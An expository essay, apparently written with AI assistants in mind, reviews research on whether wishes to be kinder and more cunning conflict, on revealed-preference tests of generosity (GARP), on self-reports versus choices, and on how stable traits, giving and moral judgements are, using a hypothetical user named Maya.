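A person can consistently want to be more cunning with some people, such as those at work, and kinder to others, such as those at home. One participant in the survey that Dolan describes came close to saying this. They said antagonism had sometimes damaged their personal relationships, but that being aggressive and thinking highly of oneself often brought promotions or new accounts in their highly competitive field. Sleep and Miller say that people see benefits in antagonism as well as harm, and give "standing up for oneself" as an example.

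But the same participant had not managed to keep the two apart, since the aggression that helped them at work had also hurt people close to them. Hudson's exercises also suggest that the two are hard to separate. The exercises involved charities and strangers rather than competitors, yet students' Machiavellianism scores fell, which should not have happened if people kept separate habits for friends and competitors. This is only weak evidence that kindness and cunning are incompatible, because a statement about manipulating people "to get my way" does not specify which people. A student might have become gentler with strangers and agreed less with the statement, but remained just as ready to outwit a competitor.

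Wanting to be more cunning and wanting to be kinder could also be compatible if a person wants to be agreeable in order to get ahead. Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, asked 591 American adults in two studies how much they wanted status (respect and admiration) and inclusion (being liked and accepted). The two desires usually went together, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55. In both studies, more Machiavellian people wanted more status. When the researchers controlled for the desire for status, more Machiavellian people did not want inclusion more than others did, and in the second study they wanted it less. The researchers suggest that people with dark traits may want to be liked mainly because it helps them gain status.

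For these people, charm would be part of being cunning. But the study's questions were about wanting to be liked, and someone can want to be kind without caring much about being liked for it. None of the questions were about whether people wanted to change. The study makes this explanation plausible for some people who want both traits, but doesn't show that it is the usual one.

### What a questionnaire counts as Machiavellian

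Cunning is a skill that need not hurt anyone. A negotiator who works out what the other side wants and prepares for it is shrewd, while one who invents a rival bid exploits the other side's trust. Someone who says they want to be more cunning, or who scores high on Machiavellianism, may have either in mind.

The Short Dark Triad's Machiavellianism scale includes statements about both exploitation and ordinary prudence. Its designers started with 13 statements on forming alliances, planning, manipulation, cynicism and reputation. They kept nine, dropping those that fitted none of the test's three traits well or fitted more than one, including three that overlapped with psychopathy. "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" is plainly about exploitation, but many kind people would agree with the statement about not telling people one's secrets. Because the score is a simple total, two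 people can get the same score by agreeing with quite different statements.

In the Slovak version, which Čopková and Šafár gave to 588 people, the average Machiavellianism score was about 27, the midpoint of a range from 9 to 45. The average for psychopathy was about 19. Ordinary people evidently find a fair amount to agree with in the Machiavellianism statements, as one would expect if some of them describe common sense. But people who scored high on Machiavellianism also tended to score high on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.60), which would be unlikely if the statements were mostly sensible precautions.

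In their second study, Mahadevan and Jordan used a longer questionnaire that divides Machiavellianism into agency (confidence), antagonism (cynicism and duplicity) and planfulness (deliberation and self-control). The 310 participants also reported how warmly they behaved towards others and how liked and accepted they felt.

| Part of Machiavellianism | Sample statement | Correlation with warm behaviour | Correlation with feeling liked |
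|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | "People look to me to get the job done" | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Antagonism | "I don't worry about other people's needs if they conflict with my own" | −0.60 | −0.22 |
| Planfulness | "I like to carefully consider the consequences before I make a decision" | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Only antagonism was associated with treating people coldly. Confident people and careful planners were, if anything, slightly warmer than others. Agency and antagonism were almost uncorrelated (−0.02), so someone could probably become more confident without becoming more duplicitous. Wanting more agency and planning therefore doesn't conflict with wanting to be kinder, though wanting more antagonism very likely does.

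The choice of questionnaire can reverse a finding. In Mahadevan and Jordan's first study, which used an older Machiavellianism scale, high scorers tended to feel less liked than other people (−0.30). High scorers on the newer scale tended to feel more liked (0.40). The two samples were different, but both came from the same online pool, and the newer scale devotes much more of its content to confidence and planning.

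The mixture of statements probably explains much, but not all, of the apparent conflict among Hudson's students. Some of those who wanted "more Machiavellianism" may have wanted to be harder to fool. Others must have wanted to manipulate people, unless they all misread a very direct statement. Nobody can say how many students were in each group without asking about the parts separately. There is hardly any research on whether people want cunning as a skill.

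Some students may have seemed torn between kindness and cunning only because they politely agreed that they wanted to be kinder and wanted just the sensible part of cunning.

### What to ask Maya

To find out whether Maya's two requests conflict, her assistant should describe what she might learn to do, without using the words "cunning" or "manipulative". She might want to get better at spotting what her colleague is planning and at presenting her own work at the right moment, or she might want him to trust her so that she can use what he tells her. If she only wants to spot his plans and time her own work well, the conflict came mostly from the wording of her requests.

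If she wants to deceive her colleague, the assistant could next ask whom else she would deceive. She might say that she would never treat a friend this way, and that her colleague has been taking credit for her work. Then her wishes apply to different people, and the assistant could ask whether she ever meant "kinder" to include him. (Her answer doesn't settle whether the assistant should help her deceive him.) If she says that she would deceive anybody who stood in her way, and also that she wants to be kind to everybody, her wishes contradict each other.

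Her reason for wanting to be kinder also matters. The assistant could ask whether she would still want this if no one at work ever noticed. If not, she may want a better reputation instead, which conflicts little with being shrewd.

Hudson's results suggest that the assistant could also ask Maya whether she would still want to start practising kindness if three months of it would make her less willing to outmanoeuvre people, including the rival she has in mind now. None of Hudson's students seems to have faced this question when choosing their tasks. A yes would mean that Maya has ranked the two wishes herself, while hesitation would reveal a conflict that two separate rating scales would not have shown.

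## What do people's choices reveal about the character they want?

When people divide money between themselves and a stranger, most choose consistently enough that a single ranking of the outcomes can explain their choices. The ranking shows how much a person will give up for someone else, but not whether they would like to be more generous. People's choices about which trait to practise, and how hard to work at it, come closer to showing what character they want. Few people choose kindness when they have many traits to pick from, but those who do seem to work at it about as hard as people who choose other traits.

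### When choices contradict each other

Samuelson's idea of inferring preferences from choices provides a test of whether those preferences are consistent. Someone who picks one thing when they could have had another seems to like the first at least as much as the second. If they then pick the second when they could have had the first for less money, they have contradicted themselves or changed their mind.

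Suppose a person has 12 to spend on payoffs for themselves and a stranger, where (2, 5) means that they get 2 and the stranger gets 5. When each unit costs 1 for themselves and 2 for the stranger, they pick (2, 5), which uses up the 12. When the prices are swapped, they pick (5, 2), which also uses up the 12. Each time, the pair they passed over would have cost only 9, leaving 3 unspent. To explain both choices, a ranking would have to put each pair strictly above the other, which is impossible.

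Now suppose they pick (8, 2) at the first prices and (2, 8) at the second. Each pair would have cost 18 at the other prices, which is more than they had. They never turned down either pair in favour of the other, so the choices are consistent. The table also shows two other people who pass the test, one who always splits equally and one who keeps everything.

| Person | Choice at prices (1, 2) | Choice at prices (2, 1) | Cost of first choice at second prices | Cost of second choice at first prices | Consistent? |
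|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys more of the dearer payoff | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | 9 | 9 | No |
| Buys more of the cheaper payoff | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 18 | 18 | Yes |
| Splits equally | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Keeps everything | (12, 0) | (6, 0) | 24 | 6 | Yes |

Comparing choices two at a time can miss a circular contradiction like the stamp collector's, so economists also follow chains of choices. If a person chooses bundle x at prices p, the choice directly reveals a preference for x over every bundle y that costs no more at those prices (p·y ≤ p·x, where p·x is the cost of x). If their choices directly reveal a preference for x over y and for y over z, they indirectly reveal a preference for x over z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that a person whose choices reveal a preference for x over z, directly or through a chain, never chooses z when x would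 have cost strictly less. The axiom says "strictly" because a person who likes two bundles equally may choose either when they cost the same.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed when a utility function, which gives each bundle a score, can explain a person's choices. Hal Varian later restated the result in terms of GARP. If a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them, meaning that the person always picked the affordable bundle with the highest score. This function can be continuous, rise as the payoffs rise, and give a mixture of two equally good bundles a score at least as high as either. If the choices break GARP, the only functions that fit them are trivial ones that give every bundle the same score.

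A person can pass the test without having such a function in mind. The equal splitter in the table, for example, may be following a rule learned in childhood.

GARP is pass or fail, so a person who slips once in fifty choices fails just like one who contradicts themselves constantly. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how severe the contradictions are. Researchers shrink every budget to the same fraction of its size, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In the first example, the person could have afforded each rejected pair with 9 of their 12, so the index is 9/12, or 0.75. Loosely, they chose as if they did not mind wasting a quarter of their money. An index of 1 means that no budget has to shrink by any noticeable amount. There is no natural pass mark, but researchers often follow Varian in using 0.95.

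Some contradictions are so slight that the index is still 1. Suppose the person picks (2, 5) at the first prices, as before, but (4, 4) at the second. At the first prices, (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, their whole budget. This breaks GARP, because they later chose (4, 4) over the cheaper (2, 5). But if the first budget had been a penny smaller, there would have been no contradiction.

### Do people give consistently?

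*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) applied this test to generosity. The researchers asked 176 students in economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. A token might be worth three points to the student who kept it and one point to the other, or the reverse. Each point was worth ten cents. Each student made 8 or 11 decisions, and the researchers picked one at random to pay out.

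The students gave more when they lost less by giving. With 40 tokens to divide, they gave away an average of 3.4 when they lost four points for each point the other person gained, and 14.8 when they lost a quarter of a point.

Eighteen of the 176 students, about 10%, contradicted themselves at least once. Yet the published article and an earlier abstract by Andreoni and Miller both state that over 98% made choices consistent with maximising a utility function. That figure ignores minor contradictions. Of the 18 students, 14 had only penny-wide contradictions, one had an index of 0.98, and three had an index below 0.95. Counting only those three as inconsistent leaves 173 of 176, or 98.3%. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) states that less than 2% of the students violated GARP, but this is true only of serious violations.

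To check whether random choosers could easily pass the test, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78% contradicted themselves over 8 decisions and 95% over 11. About 90% of the students never contradicted themselves, which is strong evidence that they were not choosing at random. The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who choose at random from only eight budgets have an average index of about 0.91.

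That last number comes from *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005), which used a much harder test. Each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates made 50 decisions by clicking on a point on a graph. Most fell short of perfect consistency but came much closer to it than random choices would. Only eight students never violated GARP, and all eight always kept everything for themselves. But 54 students (71%) had an index above 0.90, and 41 (54%) were above 0.95. Simulated people choosing at random over 50 decisions averaged only 0.60, and just 12 of 25,000 exceeded 0.90.

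The pattern does not seem limited to American students. In two studies in Japan, Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, found no violations among 85% of 78 students and 81% of 58 students. They caution that a habit of dividing money equally would produce the same result. Equal division was the closest match for about 73% of students when the stakes were small and 50% when they were larger, which may be because some people who would split 300 yen equally out of habit think more carefully about 1,600.

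People who give consistently still have very different preferences. Among Andreoni and Miller's students, 40 always kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The rest fell in between. Andreoni and Miller also gave 34 of the students five decisions in which the division of tokens was fixed and the students could choose only how much every token was worth. Eight of the 34 lowered the value in at least one decision, mostly when the other person was due to get far more than they were. They gave up money to make someone else poorer, and four of them did so in a way that fitted a coherent ranking, so envious preferences can be consistent too.

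### A ranking of payoffs is not a wish about character

These experiments reveal first-order preferences, since the options are amounts of money. Two people could both pick (8, 2) and then (2, 8), yet one might be content with how they treat strangers while the other thinks they are too generous and would like to care less about people they will never meet. No test of these choices could tell the two apart. Some of the students who kept everything may also have wished they were more generous.

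A choice can be evidence of a second-order preference if it affects later choices. Somebody who usually spends whatever is in their account might set up a standing order that sends £20 to a charity on payday. They are then arranging to act on their preference for giving rather than their preference for spending. The experiments offered no such choice, because a student who wanted to become more generous could only give away more tokens.

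Even people's present generosity, as these experiments measure it, depends on the setting. Andreoni and Miller mention two earlier "double blind" experiments, in which even the researchers could not tell who had given what. Participants gave an average of 9% in one and 15% in the other, compared with 23% for Andreoni and Miller's students when a token was worth the same to both people. Some of the apparent concern for the other person may therefore be concern about being observed.

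Fehr and Charness add that the students who kept everything may not be entirely selfish. At the best rate offered, a student gave up one dollar for every four the other person received, while many everyday favours, such as giving a stranger directions, require even less sacrifice for the good they do. Students also seem less generous than other people. In a study Fehr and Charness cite, Caltech undergraduates gave away 14% of their money, whereas a representative sample of Americans gave 39%.

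### How closely self-reports match giving

In three online studies of 1,000 participants each, Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023, *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*) compared what people say about their generosity with what they give. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to give to charity without expecting anything in return. They also decided how much of a sum to donate. The money was imaginary in the first and third studies. In the second it was £10, and one participant in twenty had one of their decisions carried out for real.

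People described themselves as more generous than their donations might suggest. In the study with real money, the average self-rating was between 6.5 and 7.2 out of 10, depending on the order of the questions, but the average donation was between £3.18 and £3.93. But the ratings and donations have no common unit. As the researchers point out, someone could rate themselves 10 out of 10 and think giving away 1% of their money is consistent with that.

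A better measure is the correlation between how generous people said they were and how much they gave. It was moderate, at 0.41 when participants donated first and 0.37 when they rated themselves first, so the ratings accounted for about 15% of the variation in donations. With imaginary money the correlations were between 0.26 and 0.34, so real stakes may have slightly strengthened the link between self-ratings and donations.

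The order of the questions affected both answers. Participants who rated their generosity before donating gave £3.93 on average, 24% more than those who donated first. Those who donated first also rated themselves as less generous, with an average of 5.4 instead of 7.1 in the first study. The researchers suggest that people like to think of themselves as altruistic and, having just said so, try to live up to it, and that deciding on a donation first reminds them how much they are prepared to give.

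This makes it harder to treat the donation as the true preference and the rating as empty talk. If donations directly reflected a fixed preference, a question asked beforehand should not change them by a quarter. If an assistant asked its users how generous they wanted to be and then watched what they gave, their giving would match the generosity they wanted more closely than if it had not asked, partly because the question had raised the donations. The assistant would learn more from choices people made before it raised the subject.

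The study concerns how generous people say they are, not how generous they want to become. The link between donations and wanting to become more generous may well be weaker, since someone can have that goal precisely because they give so little.

### Avoiding the request

Some people who give when asked would rather not have been asked. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let participants divide $10 with another person. Participants could also leave with $9, and the other person would then get nothing and never learn there had been money to divide. About a third took the $9.

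No ordinary ranking of payoffs can explain why participants gave up a dollar to leave the game. Anyone who wanted the money could have stayed and kept all $10, and anyone willing to give up a dollar could have stayed and given it to the other person. In another version, the recipient would never know that a game had taken place or where any money had come from, and hardly anybody paid to leave. People who mainly wanted to avoid feeling stingy should have left that version too, because they would still have known what they had done. Most of those who left seem to have cared about what the other person would think of them.

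Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier found similar behaviour outside the laboratory in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). They ran a door-to-door charity collection and warned some households with a flyer that gave the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, mainly because there were fewer donations under $10.

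If a household gives $5 at the door but would have opted out of the visit given the chance, its donation shows very little desire to be generous. The household gave the money to end an awkward conversation. An AI system that inferred values from donation records would overestimate this household's generosity unless it knew the circumstances of each request.

Avoiding door-to-door fundraisers is weak evidence against a wish to be kinder. A person can want to be more generous and still dislike strangers on the doorstep, or may prefer to choose their own charities. Paying a dollar to stay out of sight is harder to reconcile with that wish, because the person had just been given an easy chance to be generous.

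### Which trait people choose to practise

A person who signs up to practise a trait gives up time to do so. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) offered this choice to 377 psychology students in the United States. At the start of a 15-week term, the students named the Big Five traits they wanted to work on. The researchers encouraged them to choose one or two but set no limit, and the students chose two on average. Each week, the students then had to accept one to four small tasks, called challenges, for those traits.

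Students most often chose to work on emotional stability (60%), followed by extraversion (53%), conscientiousness (48%) and openness (29%). Only 19% chose agreeableness, although most people say on rating scales that they want to be more agreeable. People rank their wishes in much the same order, so in this case stated and revealed preferences match on which wishes are strongest.

In a study by Kemmerly and Jayawickreme, by contrast, 87 of 179 participants, almost half, chose a five-week programme on compassion over one on conscientiousness. With only these two options, many who would have preferred to become calmer or more outgoing could not say so. Participants had also just completed a short reflection task and received feedback on their traits, which may have drawn low scorers towards compassion, as it did towards honesty-humility in Thielmann and de Vries's study. People who join a study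 of self-improvement may also be unusually interested in compassion. But the result suggests that when people can choose any trait, kindness ranks low because they would rather work on other traits, not because they would refuse to work on kindness.

The students in Hudson's study who chose agreeableness seem to have put effort into it. The article reports average numbers of challenges for the whole sample, including students who did none because they had not chosen that trait. Dividing the totals among only the students who chose each trait gives about 19 completed challenges per person for agreeableness, 16 for extraversion, and 27 each for conscientiousness and emotional stability. The agreeableness group completed each challenge they accepted about twice, slightly more often than any other group. Some of their tasks, such as smiling at a stranger, were easy to repeat, but these students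 at least did what they had said they would do.

### Does wanting to change lead to change?

In the same study, the students who changed were mainly those who completed their challenges. A student who completed no extraversion challenges would be expected to become slightly less extraverted over the term, while one who completed two a week would be expected to gain about 0.17 standard deviations, a small change. Completing challenges also predicted growth in conscientiousness and emotional stability. Choosing a trait made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for how many challenges a student had completed.

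The evidence is less clear for agreeableness. Completing challenges had an estimated effect of 0.03 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.04 for the other three traits, but the margin of error just included zero. Only 70 students were working on agreeableness, so the study may have been too small to detect a real effect.

Among students who completed the same number of agreeableness challenges, those who had accepted more became less agreeable relative to the others. Hudson and colleagues suggest that accepting challenges without completing them may backfire. It is also possible that a bad term, full of deadlines and quarrels, made some students both less agreeable and less likely to finish their challenges.

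In *You can't always get what you want*, Lücke, Quintus and colleagues spent two years following 382 adults in Germany who received no such help. About two thirds were young adults, with an average age of 22, and the rest averaged 68. Participants rated their change goals at the start and their traits on four occasions. During the first year they also kept evening diaries, for 44 days on average, rating how they had behaved in the day's most memorable event.

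People who more strongly wanted to change did not change more on any of the Big Five traits. For agreeableness, the estimate was close to zero (0.007, with a range of uncertainty from −0.038 to 0.052). Those who thought it more important to change their agreeableness even became slightly less agreeable than others, but that is one significant result among many tests and could easily be chance. The diaries suggest a reason, since the wish to be agreeable did not seem to affect daily behavior. People with a stronger wish did not generally report behaving more empathetically in the events they described, after the researchers accounted for how agreeable they already were.

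Lücke and colleagues note that other studies that followed people for a year without helping them to change also found that wishes did not predict change. Studies lasting about four months have been more encouraging. According to the abstract of *Moral Migration*, a 15-week study, most participants wanted more empathic concern (feeling for others) and, especially, more perspective-taking (seeing things from another person's point of view). Those who wanted to develop these qualities tended to do so faster than those who did not. Their moral views also drifted towards a more typically liberal outlook, which they may not have had in mind when they said they wanted to be more empathic.

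Perspective-taking was the more popular of the two. It is part of kindness, but also part of the skill of cunning, so someone who wants more perspective-taking may be asking for much the same training as someone who wants to be shrewder.

In Kemmerly and Jayawickreme's study, participants made specific plans for how they would act and reviewed their progress every three days. Both groups reported short-term changes in the trait they had chosen. The study is one of the few tests of whether people can deliberately increase a moral trait, but it had no randomly assigned comparison group. The researchers say that participants may have reported what they thought was expected, or that their scores may have drifted back towards their usual level.

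The difference between the short and long studies has at least two explanations. People may really change for a few months and then slip back when they stop trying. Or they may report changes that fit the goals they remember setting because they are questioned often. Lücke and colleagues mention a study by Stieger and colleagues in which people close to the participants also noticed changes after a programme, though smaller ones than the participants reported. That suggests the changes were partly real and partly exaggerated, but it does not show how long they would last.

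### A weak wish or a hard task?

If a person says they want to be kinder but doesn't change, the wish may be weak or the change may be hard. If the wish is weak, we would expect them to choose other goals over kindness and to ignore even easy ways of being kind. If the change is hard, we would expect them to choose kindness and try, but struggle to get results, and practical help should make a difference.

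The evidence about people's choices is consistent with most people having a weak wish to change their character. That wish may still be sincere. For example, someone who spends every evening learning to manage panic attacks could also sincerely want to be kinder.

The 70 students who chose agreeableness and kept completing their challenges may not have become more agreeable, but if they didn't, a weak wish to change or a lack of effort is unlikely to be the reason. The exercises may have been the wrong ones, because smiling at strangers might do little for someone who is harsh with their family. Harder exercises did not help either, since students who completed more difficult agreeableness challenges grew slightly less in agreeableness than those who completed the same number of easy ones.

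The German adults are more puzzling. They rated agreeableness as the easiest of the five traits to change, and it was the one they least wanted to change. Yet they rated becoming more agreeable as just as important as becoming more emotionally stable, the change they wanted most. That they thought the change would be easy and still hadn't made it suggests they didn't want it very much. Perhaps they were rating how important it is to be kind rather than how important it was for them to become kinder.

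They may also have misjudged the difficulty. Becoming kinder sounds easy because each kind act is easy, but it is hard to remember to be patient at the end of a bad day. Less agreeable people expected the change to be harder. Lücke and colleagues add that such broad goals have no deadline and no obvious first step, and that people who want to change several traits at once may put too little effort into each. They also cite evidence that introverts who try to act like extraverts feel more tired and less like themselves. Something similar could be true of a blunt person who tries to be gentle.

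When people fail to change without help, we learn little about how much they wanted to. We learn more if someone has helped them make a specific plan, given them a two-minute task, and reminded them on the day. If they repeatedly ignore the task, they probably don't want to change very much, but if they do it every time and are still short-tempered in meetings, they probably need better help.

A more precise test could vary the time that practice takes, as Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving. Researchers could give people 12 hours to divide between exercises in kindness and exercises in assertiveness, and change how long each kind of exercise takes. People who want to be kinder but are put off by the time it takes should do more of the kindness exercises as these get shorter. People with only a weak wish to be kinder should spend most of their time on assertiveness almost regardless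 of how long the exercises take. If their choices also satisfied GARP, that would be evidence that they coherently rank two ways to improve themselves, without anyone having to describe their own character. It would still be a ranking of exercises, though, and some people might choose the kindness exercises only because they are more fun.

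## How long do these preferences last?

Personality traits can last for decades, and people's willingness to share money with a stranger can last for years, though less reliably. Researchers know much less about how long people keep wanting to be kinder or more cunning, because they have rarely reported results from asking the same people twice.

Most of the evidence concerns traits, giving and moral judgements, so it bears only indirectly on how long people's preferences about their own character last. Maya's wish to be kinder is separate from how kind she is (a trait), how much money she gives away (behaviour) and who she thinks deserves help (a moral judgement). These can change independently. She might be equally blunt for ten years and want to be kinder only in the weeks after a quarrel. She might also give more as her salary rises while her views on who deserves it stay the same.

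### What a retest correlation measures

To measure stability, researchers usually give the same people the same questionnaire twice and correlate the two sets of scores. Suppose this retest correlation is 0.60 and the scores follow a bell curve. If we pick two people at random, the one who scored higher the first time will score higher again in about 70% of cases.

Some of the gap between 0.60 and 1 comes from error rather than change, because people misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer in a bad mood. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The standard correction for error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.80 both times, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.75. People who had not changed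 would produce a correlation of only 0.80 on such a questionnaire, so 0.60 should be compared with 0.80 rather than 1.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliability. If the reliability were 0.90, the same observed correlation would be corrected to 0.67, and if it were 0.60, the correlation would be corrected to 1. The correction also works only for groups, and no formula can show how much of a drop in Maya's own ratings is error.

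Retesting after different intervals also helps to separate error from real change, because error lowers the correlation about as much after a week as after ten years, whereas real change builds up. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), a blog post on research methods, uses this idea to estimate the stability of personality traits from three rounds of data. The observed correlations over 20 years ran from 0.72 to 0.85. Correcting for error raised the lowest to 0.83, which implies a correlation above 0.99 from one year to the next. An older estimate of 0.98 a year compounds to only 0.67 over 20 years. Three rounds are too few to check whether change compounds in this way. If part of personality never changes, the correlation would level off instead of falling towards zero.

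A retest correlation measures how well people keep their places relative to one another, which Noba's *Personality Stability and Change*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, calls differential stability. If everyone became kinder by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* followed 251 college students from age 18 to 40 and found that their traits and life goals were moderately to highly stable by this measure. Yet on average, their Big Five scores rose and they rated their life goals as less important. An assistant works for one person, so it should take account of a goal that has faded even if everyone else's has faded too.

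### How stable is generosity?

Even personality traits shift a good deal over very long periods. In *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) compared the personality scores of 1,795 Americans in adolescence with their scores 50 years later, and used separate samples to estimate measurement error. After correction for that error, the average correlation between the earlier and later scores was 0.31.

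The best long-run evidence on generosity comes from studies of social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own. The usual test, the slider measure, asks people six times to divide points between themselves and a stranger. In one question, the stranger can get anything from 50 to 100 points, and the chooser gives up one point for each extra point the stranger gets. The answers are combined into an angle, so someone who averages 85 points for themselves and 70 for the stranger scores about 30 degrees. Anything between about 22 and 57 degrees counts as prosocial.

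In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) gave this test to American online workers six times between 2015 and 2019, with real money at stake. They began with 1,009 people and could compare the first and last scores of 397. The same people also played two games, making one decision in each. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The table also includes two personality measures from other studies, which Frei and colleagues use for comparison. One, the dark factor, is a general tendency behind traits such as Machiavellianism.

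| Measure | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dark factor | 4 years | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | 4 years | 0.68 |
| Social value orientation | 4 years | 0.58 |
| Social value orientation | 2 years | 0.64 |
| Dictator game | 2 years | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 years | 0.33 |

The gap in stability between personality traits and generosity is probably smaller than it looks. A personality questionnaire averages many answers, so errors partly cancel out, whereas the slider measure averages six decisions and each game uses only one. An earlier analysis of the same online workers found that slider scores taken a week apart had a correlation of 0.79. Few people's values change in a week, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must be measurement error. Dividing the four-year correlation of 0.58 by 0.79 gives a rough corrected correlation of 0.73.

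*Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) found similar results in monthly tests of 495 adults in the Netherlands from January to June 2021, using hypothetical points. The lowest correlation was 0.66, between the first month and the last. Correlations between neighbouring months rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end, the highest in the study, perhaps because people settled into a way of answering or because the less careful ones dropped out. The researchers also removed about 14% of the responses because the six decisions did not fit together. This excludes careless answers, but it would also exclude anyone whose preferences really are incoherent, so the correlations describe the stability of people who are already fairly coherent.

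In an earlier study, Bakker and Dijkstra retested students after three months, but published accounts of the result differ. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, who include Bakker and Dijkstra, report a correlation of 0.60 for 86 students, while Frei and colleagues report 0.698 for 89. Different rules for excluding inconsistent answers might explain the discrepancy. Over the same interval, the Dutch adults' correlations were between 0.71 and 0.81, so the students' scores were either clearly less stable or almost as stable, depending on which account is right. Frei and colleagues did find that younger people's scores changed more.

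Frei and colleagues found that some parts of generosity were more stable than others over four years. The correlation was 0.55 for the question that set helping the stranger against harming them, and 0.24 for the question that set sharing fairly against giving the stranger as much as possible. People seem to be more consistent about whether a stranger's interests count than about how much they count. If the same is true of wishes, it would be safer to remember that Maya wants to think of other people than to remember exactly how much of her own time she wants to give up.

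### Answers that last longer than choices

In one long study, people's answers to survey questions were much more stable than their choices in experiments with money. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) used data collected in villages in rural Paraguay in 2002, 2007, 2009 and 2010. The surveys asked villagers what share of people they trusted, whether it was bad to buy something stolen, and whether they would get back at someone who had put them in a difficult position. Almost all the answers correlated significantly from one round to another, and trust in fellow villagers was quite stable between 2002 and 2010.

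The experiments gave weaker evidence of stability. In 2007 and 2009, villagers played four versions of a game in which they divided money with another household. None of the four amounts in 2007 significantly predicted the corresponding amount in 2009. Some comparisons between different games did find a relationship. For example, people who sent more money in a trust game in 2002 tended to give more in 2007. The 2009 round covered only two villages, so the estimates are very imprecise, and the villagers' generosity may have been more stable than the games could show.

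Misunderstanding probably explains part of the difference. The villagers had a median of five years of schooling. One question offered them either 50,000 guaraníes for certain or an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble could not pay less than the certain sum, but 19% in 2007 and 27% in 2009 chose the certain sum even after a second explanation. Lost income, illness and theft were only weakly related to people's choices in the games, which also suggests error rather than changes in their lives.

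Stable survey answers don't necessarily reveal people's social preferences better than their choices do. Most of the survey questions were about trust, which depends on how other people behave as well as on one's own values. Chuang and Schechter add that answers may be stable because people have a settled picture of themselves or know what they are supposed to say. Similarly, someone who says every year that they want to be kinder may have a lasting wish to be, or may have learned that this is the expected answer.

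More specific questions also tended to get more stable answers. Trust in close neighbours was usually more stable than trust in fellow villagers, which was more stable than trust in people in general, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. A wish to be more patient with one's brother may likewise be more stable than a wish to be kinder, if only because people have to decide each time what "kinder" covers.

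Chuang and Schechter also review earlier experiments. Only one of those on social preferences compared more than 100 people over time. In that study, Carlsson and colleagues (2014) had 196 people in Vietnam decide how much to put into a common pot, in a game they played twice, six years apart. The correlations between the two rounds were between 0.12 and 0.28. They were statistically significant, so social preferences show some stability over long periods, but even at 0.28 the earlier choices account for only 8% of the variation in the later ones. Published studies may also overstate stability, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write it up and journals are less likely to accept it.

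### Moral judgements that reverse within days

People sometimes reverse a moral judgement within days, or even within an hour. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and made 60 choices in each. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people, out of 1,410 who began, who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

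When a choice was repeated, participants departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. Answering ten times by coin toss would give a rate of about 38%, so 20% is about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

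A count of reversals cannot separate a change of mind from noise, so the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices within 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Reversals on close calls are probably noise if the participant's weights stay the same, but a shift in the weights may mean the participant changed their mind.

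The two kinds of instability usually went together. The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure. 147 people were stable in both their answers and their weights, and 153 were unstable in both. Another 55 reversed many answers while their weights stayed much the same, and 49 shifted their weights but reversed few answers. A median split classes about half of any group as unstable, however steady the group is, so these numbers don't show how common real changes of mind are.

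The participants with stable answers tended to rely more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they thought was important. Only the second would be a good reason to update an AI system. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which it was from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

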